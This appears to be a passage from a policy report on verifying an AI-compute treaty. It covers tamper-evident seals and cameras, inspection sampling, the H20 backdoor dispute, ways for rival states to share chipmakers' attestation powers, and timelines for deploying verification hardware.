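
According to KU Leuven, a Battering RAM attack may leave no trace, so an inspector who opened the server a week later might find every component in place and working normally. Evidence of tampering has to come from something that records the server being opened, such as a seal, an enclosure or a camera.

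The prover has had its existing servers for years and could have copied their keys before negotiations began. Seals applied later would not stop it from using those copies, so inspectors would need to replace the keys when they apply the seals. Sakurai mentions that Intel's SGX has a factory reset that clears information an attacker might use to forge reports. A reset is unlikely to help with a secret in a chip's fuses, like the one Shen and Qin extracted, so a verifier might have to exclude EPYC Milan servers.

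Cameras are closer to being ready for use than tamper-proof enclosures. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have cameras, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses tamper-evident cameras that its inspectors examine on site. The data centre's existing cameras belong to the prover, so a verifier would want to install and seal its own. The prover would then worry about what else the verifier's cameras might see.

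Most of the cost would come from repairs. If technicians open each server twice a year, which is a guess, a site with 1,250 servers would have about seven openings a day. A camera can show that a technician opened a server, but it may not show what the technician did inside, so whoever reseals the server would also have to watch the repair. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms outside the cameras' view.

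### How many servers to inspect

If the prover has altered a share *p* of its servers and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that all *n* are unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So:

chance of finding at least one altered server = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the servers are altered, inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered server when (0.99)^*n* falls to 0.05, where *n* is the number they inspect. That gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so they need to inspect 299 servers, or 300 in round numbers.

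| Share of servers altered | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. If 1% of servers are compromised, inspectors need to check about 277 servers in a fleet of 2,000, and just under 300 in a fleet of 200,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

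Fleet size does affect which row of the table a treaty needs. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, 1% is 1,000 GPUs. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, those GPUs would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so a verifier could tolerate missing them. In a national fleet of 2 million GPUs, 1% is 20,000, which could finish the same run in less than five months, so a verifier would want to detect 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 inspections.

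The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered server they open. If they notice only half, they need about 600 inspections instead of 300. If the prover copied a key and then restored the server, inspectors will not notice the alteration, however many servers they open. To detect key theft, they would look for broken, missing or counterfeit seals.

Opening a server and checking its seal does no harm, but taking a chip apart layer by layer to confirm its circuits destroys it. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this to a random sample of chips. At $30,000 per chip, each inspection of 300 H100s would cost $9 million.

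### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips. It divides attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups and states. For the first two, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. For states, an attack only has to leave evidence that somebody can find later, as with nuclear safeguards, because a state that knows it will probably be caught has a reason not to try.

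Seals and cameras are also practical because they can be added to existing servers. No one has shown that any AI chip can withstand attack by a state laboratory, and waiting for one that can might delay a treaty for a long time.

The nuclear comparison is limited, though, because copying a key from a chip leaves the original in place. Inspectors can discover that a state has diverted uranium by weighing what remains, but a copied key creates no shortage to measure. Chip inspectors therefore depend much more on an unbroken record of who opened which equipment.

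Evidence can also arrive too late. A forbidden training run might finish between two annual inspections, and the prover would keep the resulting model. The interval between inspections therefore has to be shorter than the shortest run the treaty is meant to prevent. In the example of 20,000 hidden GPUs, inspectors would need to visit at least every four months or so.

Tamper-proof hardware would avoid both problems if it worked. Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that could respond to an intrusion by erasing the chip's secrets or permanently disabling it, so nobody would have to arrive in time. But they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security, and a false alarm could destroy a working $30,000 chip. Such enclosures would also be new equipment, so they offer little to a program that has to start soon.

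Another risk of relying on supposedly tamper-proof chips is that a hidden weakness would undermine every copy at once, and the verifier might go on trusting them all. When AMD added firmware defences after BadRAM, customers had reason to think the problem was solved, but Battering RAM defeated those defences the following year. Seals, cameras and visits can each fail too, but a prover would have to defeat them separately.

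For a hurried program, evidence of tampering looks like the better standard, though it cannot reveal a flaw that the chipmaker built in. Some seals will break by accident, and a prover that had cheated would claim an accident too. The verifier would therefore have to treat any server with a gap in its seal or camera record as unattested from the start of the gap, even if all its signatures were valid, until inspectors had checked it, replaced its keys and resealed it.

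## Trusting the chipmaker: the H20 dispute and verification between rival states

Seals and cameras cannot reveal a hidden function the chipmaker built in. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised this worry publicly on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over the H20, the Hopper chip the company was selling to Chinese customers.

### What the regulator asked and what NVIDIA answered

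The regulator worried that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). It told NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets an outsider disable it. Under Chinese law, a summons is not normally a penalty.

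A later article in Fortune (2025) links the Chinese officials' questions to discussions in the United States about putting backdoors and kill switches into NVIDIA products. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress, so Beijing could reasonably ask whether NVIDIA had started tracking the chips it exported.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against ever adding such features. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, later told journalists in Taipei that the company had "put to rest" the question of backdoors, Tom's Hardware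 reports. The regulator does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Nothing NVIDIA published could have settled the dispute. The blog post recommends independent validation but contains no test results. NVIDIA's attestation system would not have helped either, because China doubted NVIDIA itself. One working backdoor would prove the regulator right, but no number of clean tests can prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has none. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

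The blog post also contains an objection to treaty verification. A verifier would want some functions that the chip's owner cannot switch off, and NVIDIA calls a built-in control of that kind a permanent flaw. A treaty mechanism would differ from a backdoor because both governments would know about it and have agreed to it. But a mistake in it could still expose every chip at once, as NVIDIA warns.

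### Where the dispute stands

By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In December, President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip. Within days, White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025).

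In July, an American official said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, but most of each company's American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

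On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of these products in China in the quarter ending 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

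It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear of backdoors. Beijing also wants to depend less on American technology, which gives it a reason to restrict imports even if it considers the chips safe. The deliveries it approved suggest that it tolerates NVIDIA chips for commercial work, even if it distrusts them for government use.

NVIDIA's board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company's compliance teams will report directly to the committee. This may reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing another reason to doubt that NVIDIA would refuse a request from the American government.

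A treaty could conveniently begin with the chips in Hong Kong. 600,000 H200s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five days if a developer could use them all together. Inspectors could record each chip's public key while the chips are still in storage, and set some aside for examination before anyone installs them.

### Spying, shutdown and false reports

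China complained that the H20 could harm the chip's owner. A treaty would add a second concern, that a chip might give a verifier false information to benefit the chip's owner.

| Chips | Verifier | What the verifier fears | What the prover fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips in China | United States | Tampering by the owner | Spying or remote shutdown |
| Huawei chips in China | United States | False reports arranged with the maker | Loss of design secrets |
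| NVIDIA chips in the United States | China | False reports arranged with the maker | Loss of design secrets |

China can partly protect itself against spying and shutdown because it controls the networks in its own data centres and can block messages that might activate a hidden function or carry secrets out. Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that many worries about backdoors in a rival's security hardware shrink if the designer has no access to the finished device. But blocking messages would not stop a function that activates on a certain date or responds to a pattern hidden in ordinary data. China would also have to examine every firmware update, since those come from NVIDIA.

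False reports are harder to guard against. An American verifier cannot block a false report from a Huawei chip, because it looks the same as a true one. The verifier needs either evidence about how Huawei designed and made the chip or a source of information outside the chip.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

An American verifier would first need to know whether Chinese accelerators can produce attestations. Public evidence about Huawei's chips is limited. The clearest example is *Ascend-CC* (2024), which presents a confidential-computing design for the Ascend 910A, a Huawei chip for training and running AI models in data centres.

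The researchers implemented their design on a Huawei Atlas 300T card and tested it with large language models. They report that it caused minimal loss of performance and required no changes to the AI software. The chip has 32 cores for neural-network calculations and four general-purpose cores with built-in support for cryptography. Normally, Huawei's software copies the model and its data into the chip's memory before the work begins, so a confidential mode has to protect that transfer, as NVIDIA's does.

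The experiment is good evidence that an Ascend chip can support confidential computing, but it does not show that Huawei sells the feature or that the newer Ascend models in Chinese data centres have it. A treaty negotiator would need to ask Huawei whether each chip has its own secret key, how the key gets onto the chip, and whether the chip refuses unsigned firmware. A firmware update might add some missing functions, but it could not add a missing hardware key.

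Even a complete system would put Huawei in the position NVIDIA is in today. Huawei would create the keys and approve the firmware, and an American verifier would have to trust it on both.

### Sharing the maker's powers

A chipmaker has five powers over attestation, and each could help a prover cheat. Two rival states could share these powers or check how the chipmaker uses them, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI chips.

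| Power | What a dishonest maker could do | How to share or check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating device keys | Keep copies, or certify chips that do not exist | Inspectors watch the process and record public keys | Permanent inspectors at factories |
| Signing firmware | Approve firmware that gives false reports | Each version needs both sides' approval | Disclosure of source code, slower security fixes |
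| Publishing reference values | List a harmful version as approved | Both sides compile the code and compare hashes | Disclosure of source code and build tools |
| Running the attestation service | Give false results or cut one side off | A neutral body runs it, or each side has a copy | Staff, servers and the maker's data |
| Revoking keys | Ignore a stolen key or reject honest chips | Either side can suspend a key pending inspection | Inspections after false alarms |

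**Device keys.** Inspectors from both sides would watch as each new chip generated its own key pair and output only the public key. They would record that key and sign its certificate alongside the maker. If the maker later certified a chip that did not exist, the certificate would lack the inspectors' signatures and the verifier would reject it.

Inspectors can see the equipment, but not what happens inside the chip. A hidden circuit could reveal the private key or generate keys that the maker can predict. Watching key creation therefore works only if inspectors also have reason to trust the chip's design. It is too late to do this for chips already in use, but inspectors could still record their public keys at each data centre, which would expose imaginary chips but not copied keys.

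The location of the factories also creates a political problem. According to AsiaOne, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Taiwan might not welcome permanent inspectors from Beijing, so the two states might have to choose inspectors from other countries or move the key-creation step elsewhere.

**Firmware signatures.** A chip could require two separate signatures, but the boot code of an installed chip may be able to check only one. The two sides can get around this by splitting a single signing key between them. In RSA, a common signature method, the signer takes a number *m* calculated from the firmware and raises it to a secret power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by a public number *N*. Suppose each side holds one part of the secret, so that *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂. Each side does its part of the calculation, and they multiply the results:

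*m*^*d*₁ × *m*^*d*₂ = *m*^(*d*₁ + *d*₂) = *m*^*d* (mod *N*)

The result is an ordinary signature, which the chip can check without any new circuits. Neither side can produce it alone.

Sharing a signing key works best when the two sides generate a new one together, so that nobody ever has the whole secret. But the maker of already installed chips has their signing key. NVIDIA could give away two halves of its key and keep the original, and it can't prove that it deleted every copy. A Caliptra chip with blank fuses for the owner's key could accept a new shared key, but an H100 may have no equivalent.

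Shared signing also lets either state block an urgent security fix. Aarne and Petrie discuss the same problem with rule updates in their own system, and consider requiring a supermajority instead of unanimous approval. With only two states, a supermajority would require at least one outside party. Approvals could also have an expiry date, so that both sides have to keep cooperating, with an extension if they disagree.

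**Reference values.** A signature from the verifier means little if the verifier cannot read the code. Once both sides have reviewed the source code, each can compile it and compare hashes with the other, so the same review serves for signatures and reference values. If the maker refuses to hand over its code, reviewers could read it in a guarded room and compile it on equipment that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues' proposal to emulate a compliant start-up would fit the same arrangement.

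**The attestation service** is probably the easiest power to share, because sharing it requires no change to any chip. The maker would supply its certificates and reference values in bulk, and each state would check every report on its own servers. If their results for a report differed, the raw evidence would show which was wrong. A neutral body would mainly help states that lack the staff to check reports themselves.

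**Revocation.** The power to reject a key is more sensitive, because a state could use it to make compliant chips look illegal. Suspending a key until inspectors have examined the chip is safer than cancelling it outright, but a state might still suspend keys just to get inspectors into a site that interests it. Harack and colleagues warn that states can abuse inspections on request in a similar way unless the rules carefully define the scope of those inspections. A yearly limit on suspensions would reduce the temptation, though a major leak of keys could use up the year's quota in a day.

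### Comparing a finished chip with its design

All of these measures assume that the chip contains what its maker says it contains. Inspectors could test that by taking some chips apart:

1. The maker gives both sides a hash of the chip's layout file, the drawing that the factory used to make it. The maker can no longer alter the file without changing the hash.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random, preferably from machines already in use, so that the maker cannot prepare clean samples.
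3. A laboratory opens each package and removes the chip's layers one at a time by polishing, with chemicals or with a beam of ions. It photographs each layer with an electron microscope.
4. Software joins the photographs together and compares the transistors and wires with the layout file.

Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a leading-edge chip after manufacture, except perhaps with methods that destroy it.

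The H100's main chip has an area of about 814 square millimetres. A microscope that records one point every 5 nanometres would need about 33 trillion points to cover a single layer. At 100 million points per second, that would take almost four days, and the chip has more than a dozen layers. The smallest features might need finer images. By this rough estimate, a laboratory with several microscopes could image one chip in a few weeks, but it would struggle with hundreds.

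Inspectors may not need to examine hundreds of chips. The factory prints each layer through a mask, a kind of stencil, so a circuit hidden in the masks appears in every chip made from them, and examining a handful would be enough. A maker could produce a separate batch with different masks, but a full set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars. Inspectors would need the roughly 300 samples calculated earlier only if they suspected that the maker had altered about 1% of the chips.

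Inspectors could also examine only part of each chip. The same microscope could photograph a Caliptra block in less than two minutes per layer. Because of the decoy problem, though, they would also have to trace the circuits that control how the rest of the chip starts up.

Some changes might not appear in the photographs. A maker can alter a transistor's behaviour by changing the impurities in its silicon, without moving any wires. Even if the chip matches the layout file, somebody still has to establish that the layout itself contains nothing harmful, and no team could check its tens of billions of transistors by hand.

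### What a scan would expose

The layout file is more sensitive than the photographs. China can already take apart the NVIDIA chips it has bought, so photographs would add little to what its own laboratories could learn. A labelled layout would show what each part does and how NVIDIA arranged its calculating units and memory. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress, so it would be reluctant to hand over a file that would help China copy them.

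Huawei and China would have similar worries. Detailed photographs of an Ascend chip could help American officials judge how well Chinese factories make advanced chips, and so where export controls would hurt most. The layout of either country's chips would also show where the secret keys are stored, which would help anyone planning a physical attack.

The two sides could limit what inspectors learn by automating the comparison in a laboratory that they guard together. The computer would hold the layout and the photographs, report only "match" or the position of a difference, and then erase both. Dust and damage from polishing would cause false alarms, though, and a person would have to look at each suspicious area. If there were thousands of such areas, the inspectors would see much of the chip.

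### Two approaches to verifiable confidential computing

An agreement can rely less on the chipmaker if another device also records what the chips do. Harack and colleagues describe two approaches, one that uses features of the AI chips and one that uses separate hardware. Both are meant to approximate what Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing, in which a prover can show, without revealing its data, that all its computations followed agreed rules.

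The approaches have the same basic structure:

1. While the prover's data centre works, trusted hardware hashes the data involved, including code and model weights. The verifier can receive these hashes without learning the data.
2. The prover later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which the two sides have built and now guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier hashes.
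3. The neutral data centre checks whether the work followed the rules, and can use secret tests from the verifier. Only the results leave the building.

The hashes are called cryptographic commitments because the prover cannot later substitute different data. They also let the verifier check a small sample. A prover might commit to a million pieces of data, then reveal only the few hundred that the verifier picks at random.

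In the first approach, the AI chips' own confidential-computing features produce the commitments. Some leading chips already have these features, so Harack and colleagues think the approach could be rolled out quickly across an important part of the world's AI hardware. But a dishonest maker could use any of its five powers to falsify the commitments. The approach would also leave out Chinese accelerators that lack a confidential mode.

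In the second approach, new devices in the network produce commitments about all the traffic between the chips. Inspectors confirm that the chips connect only through these devices and then monitor the connections. This approach does not require trusting the AI chips, so the same equipment could cover NVIDIA and Huawei products.

The network devices would also be easier for rivals to trust. They have a narrow purpose and do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory or test them thoroughly afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest hardware outside the AI chip might need only several months of focused work. They also say many questions about this approach's difficulty, cost and duration remain open, so their estimate looks optimistic. Like FlexHEG's interlock, network devices would miss work done within a single rack.

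The two approaches can run side by side. A prover helped by its chipmaker would then have to deceive the network devices as well, and any difference between the two sets of commitments would expose it. Harack and colleagues also suggest hashing the same data with several algorithms for extra security. Pairing an American algorithm with a Chinese one, such as SHA-256 with SM3, would let each side rely on the one it preferred.

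Both approaches still depend partly on the chipmaker. The neutral data centre has to run large AI models, so it will probably need its own NVIDIA or Huawei chips. The problem is smaller there, because inspectors can isolate a single building and stop a backdoor from sending anything out. They could also repeat important tests on both makers' chips and compare the results.

### Existing designs or a new one

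The remaining choice is where the trusted hardware should come from, which Aarne and Petrie consider for FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure. They expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, which would be better than nothing. For a permanent standard, the body could establish trust in existing designs, jointly develop a new one, or combine overlapping parts from rival countries.

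Existing designs look cheaper and faster to adopt, but Aarne and Petrie point out that commercial security features often depend on the rest of one company's system, so other makers could not easily copy them. Companies also rush to release new chips before their competitors, and customers seldom have the skill to notice the resulting weaknesses.

Open-source projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan avoid much of this, but a suspicious state might still fear that the original designers deliberately planted a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that the National Security Agency may have weakened. The DES key was too short, but some of the design choices that worried outsiders turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was secret at the time. The suspicion lasted for years because the designers had not explained those choices.

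In a joint design, engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other from the start, and a choice that made sense only as a backdoor would stand out. An international review could demand the same explanations for an existing design, at less cost. The review would work less well if the original designers had left or nobody had recorded their reasons.

Countries that could not cooperate this closely might each supply a security processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if any of the two processors' outputs differed, instead of relying on a majority vote among three processors. A third country could trust the combination as long as it believed the two suppliers were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost to be tolerable, for example a rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But either supplier could lock the other side's chips by making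 its own processor give a different output, which is close to the remote shutdown that China feared in the H20.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each side could make the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other side's chips. Each would then have a strong reason to make enclosures that its rival could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there might let one side restrict the other's computing.

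Aarne and Petrie think that experts can check existing firmware, software and processor logic well enough to adapt them. Physical protection is harder to verify, though, and may need a new joint design. That could take years, so if the program had to start quickly, the two sides might have to rely on seals, cameras and inspectors in the meantime.

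## How much time each component saves

Using existing roots of trust could save a hurried verification program several years, mostly because data centres could keep the chips they have already installed. A root of trust is a small part of an accelerator, so reusing a proven design in a new chip would probably save only months. The manufacturer would still have to make and test the new chip, and data centres would still have to replace their old ones.

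### The three components compared

| | NVIDIA's confidential-computing firmware | Caliptra | Trusted platform modules (TPMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in installed chips? | Yes, in Hopper and later GPUs | Possibly in some accelerators, but no maker has named one | In many AI servers, but not in the AI chips |
| What it can attest today | The GPU's identity, firmware and security settings | The identity and firmware of a chip that contains it | The host's start-up software |
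| Who must cooperate | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD for evidence about the program | The chipmaker and the chip's owner | The server's owner and the motherboard's maker |
| What must still be built | Attestation outside confidential mode, timed replies, logs of activity | Accelerators that contain it and obey it | A reliable link between the host and its GPUs |
| Remaining trust assumption | NVIDIA kept no copies of keys and hid nothing in the firmware | The chip matches the published design and gives Caliptra true measurements | The motherboard reports truthfully and the TPM stays in its server |

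A program could begin using TPMs within weeks, but the harder work on the GPUs would remain. Caliptra would save time mainly on future accelerators. NVIDIA's firmware would save the most time because it is already in the chips a treaty would cover, but this depends on NVIDIA's help and on keys that can withstand attack by a state.

### How ready the missing parts are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. These ratings bear most directly on a treaty:

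| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Electricity monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative owners, near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Counting a chip's operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D |
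| Trusted execution environments secure enough for governance | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |

The deployable mechanisms mostly use information that data centres already collect and a prover could falsify. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. The ratings are cautious because the paper takes the more conservative view where its sources disagree. Prototypes that record training suggest that proof of training is a little more mature than its rating indicates.

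The paper describes three designs for counting operations, and each suits a different route for a verification program:

- **New firmware on installed GPUs** could adapt the chips' existing performance counters. This is the cheapest design and the weakest against a determined cheat, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging.
- **Hardware added beside existing chips** could count operations with a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect, but it is also a single point of failure.
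- **New accelerators** could contain thousands of tiny blocks that each track a usage allowance. An H100-sized chip could hold 10,000 of them in less than 1% of its area. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, though each would be physically exposed.

### Published lead times

Estimates for these routes range from one to eight years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers the work of making chips tamper-resistant. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne estimate how long new accelerators would take to replace old ones.

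| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | A processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | More secure new chips, including turnover of the stock | 2–5 years |
| CNAS | Development by leading chip firms | 18 months–4 years |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing the CNAS authors | Wide deployment after that development | A further 4 years |
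| Petrie and Aarne | New accelerators, until old ones stop mattering for frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 years |

Scher and Thiergart assume political support comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their figures. They estimate one to three years for firmware licences, one to four for trusted execution environments and two to four for timed location checks. These ranges seem long for features that installed chips already partly support. One reason is that nobody knows whether the keys in an H100 would survive an attack by a state, and if they would not, the functions might need new chips.

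Petrie and Aarne add two ranges to reach their total. The first is one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, which they call a rough estimate because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The second is 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old chips to lose their importance, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI. They count from when manufacturers begin active work, so any negotiation beforehand would add to the total.

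The second range depends on rapid growth. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the new root of trust, the old chips would provide one-eighth of the total after three years. With growth of 50% a year, that would take about five years. A treaty that capped chip production would therefore slow its own verification program, unless owners removed old chips faster than usual.

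Old chips can also remain dangerous after they are no longer commercially important. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 100,000 retired H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The treaty's parties would have to track or destroy these chips, and none of the published estimates includes time for that.

### OpenAI's nine-month chip

AI may be making chip design faster. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom. They took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. OpenAI used its own AI models for parts of the work. Tom's Hardware says a new custom chip usually takes 18 months to two years, and notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing logic from earlier designs.

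The nine months cover only part of the project. The body of OpenAI's announcement makes clear that they end at tape-out, although its summary describes them as the time "from design to production". *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that design work began in mid-2024 and that tape-out came in November 2025, about 16 months after the first team members were hired. By August 2026 OpenAI had only engineering samples, and a revised version was in the factory. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year.

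If that forecast is right, the nine months will be about a quarter of the time from initial design to large-scale output. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists the work that remains after tape-out: testing the silicon, raising the share of chips that work, building complete systems and maturing the software. Futurum adds that limited capacity for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, could delay deployment more than design does.

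A treaty chip would need further work that OpenAI did not have to do for Jalapeño, because two rival governments, and not just the chip's developer, would have to be satisfied that it was sound. Jalapeño is good evidence that a company with strong AI models and an experienced partner can design a chip quickly, but weak evidence of how quickly a rival state could come to trust one.

### What reuse can shorten

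Reuse saves the most time on circuit design, key infrastructure and standards. A chipmaker that adopts Caliptra gets a finished, audited block, and a program that uses NVIDIA's GPUs would not have to build a key system from scratch. Common standards for attestation and TPMs would save the two sides from negotiating every message format.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, or six months to two years for a team of 20. Starting from Caliptra or OpenTitan could avoid part of that work. The saving would be smaller in a new accelerator, because engineers design the security block in parallel with the rest of the chip. A ready-made block brings tape-out forward only if the security block would otherwise have been finished last.

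Adversarial testing takes nearly as long for a reused part as for a new one. Earlier tests mostly assumed a commercial attacker, so experts would have to repeat them assuming the attacker is a state laboratory. A widely used design helps because researchers have already found some of its flaws, but a prover's engineers have had just as long to study it.

Reusing existing hardware doesn't speed up an agreement on keys either. It may even make agreement harder, because NVIDIA already holds the powers that the two governments would want to divide.

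Inspectors also have to check the actual chips, even when the design is familiar. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys ways to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. A verifier would need several techniques, and each takes time.

Baker and colleagues say on-chip mechanisms still need further research, and much of that research lies outside the root of trust. Caliptra supplies some of the open security hardware they ask for, chiefly for secure boot. If the treaty restricted training, all three routes would need software that can recognise a disguised training run, and Caliptra does not help with that.

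### A schedule for each route

The schedules below show how the stages might add up. The durations are in months and are illustrative, except the 32 months for replacing old accelerators, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range.

| Stage | New firmware | Added hardware | New accelerators | Does reuse shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on rules, keys and signatures | 6 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Design and build | 6 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
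| Adversarial testing and repairs | 6 | 9 | 12 | Slightly |
| Install or replace, and inspect | 9 | 12 | 32 | Only by keeping old chips |
| **Total** | **27** | **39** | **68** | |

For new firmware, the six months of design match Petrie's 2024 guess for a robust version of firmware licensing. NVIDIA could distribute the finished update in days. Inspectors would need most of the final nine months to visit sites, record each GPU's public key and confirm that owners had installed the update. This schedule already assumes that the program can reuse NVIDIA's keys and secure boot, without which the firmware route would not be possible.

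The schedule for added hardware is close to a more detailed estimate by Scher and Thiergart, who allow one to two years to develop the equipment and another year to mass-produce and install it. Adding hardware needs less help from the accelerator's maker, but data-centre owners would have to let technicians open their servers. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready to deploy in one to three years, and estimate that adapting existing methods would take only 2 to 10 person-years. Much of that time would go into testing the enclosures and fitting them around normal repairs.

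New accelerators would take more than five and a half years in this example. The figures also assume that makers put the new root of trust into every leading product on the first attempt. A maker that missed one design cycle would have to wait for the next.

If an open root of trust halved the design stage, the added-hardware schedule would fall from 39 months to 33, and the new-accelerator schedule from 68 to 59. Both estimates are generous because the security block is only part of the design. By comparison, using firmware on installed GPUs instead of waiting for new accelerators would save 41 months.

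In the slower routes, an early start would save more time than reuse does. If companies designed and tested the technology before negotiations began, the three schedules would fall to 15, 18 and 38 months. Some of this preparation might be wasted if governments later chose different rules, but much of it, such as testing whether keys can be extracted, would be useful under almost any agreement.

A program could also begin with measures that do not depend on a root of trust. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chips and inspections to count them would each take less than a year. They also suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128 and severely limiting data transfer between them. Running a language model mostly requires sending text between groups, while training normally requires exchanging far more data about the model's weights. Developers might learn to train with less communication,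 however. Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to take less than two years to put in place with existing types of equipment. A root of trust saves less time wherever a cruder measure like this would be good enough.

### Covering 20 million chips

The final stage of each schedule depends on how many chips the program must reach. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, using Epoch AI's data, only part is easy to find:

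| Group | Chips |
|---|---|
| Traced to a specific owning company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China but not to a specific company | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |

Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million chips. It searched public sources for large sites, so governments could quickly improve on this by declaring their data centres. But neither a firmware update nor an enclosure helps with chips that their owners never declare. An update to NVIDIA's firmware would also leave out other makers' chips, so a program might need several updates, each negotiated and tested separately.

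Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024, when they put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. The stock has grown since then, so a single year now looks optimistic for producing and installing new equipment worldwide. At eight chips per server, 20.2 million chips would need about 2.5 million enclosures. A factory making a hypothetical 100,000 enclosures a month would take 25 months. If each installation took one technician two hours, installing them all would occupy about 2,500 technicians for a year.

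Starting with the largest sites would be much faster. The 3 million chips in buildings that have been located would need about 380,000 enclosures, which the same factory could make in less than four months. This order also suits a treaty on large training runs, because such runs normally need thousands of chips.

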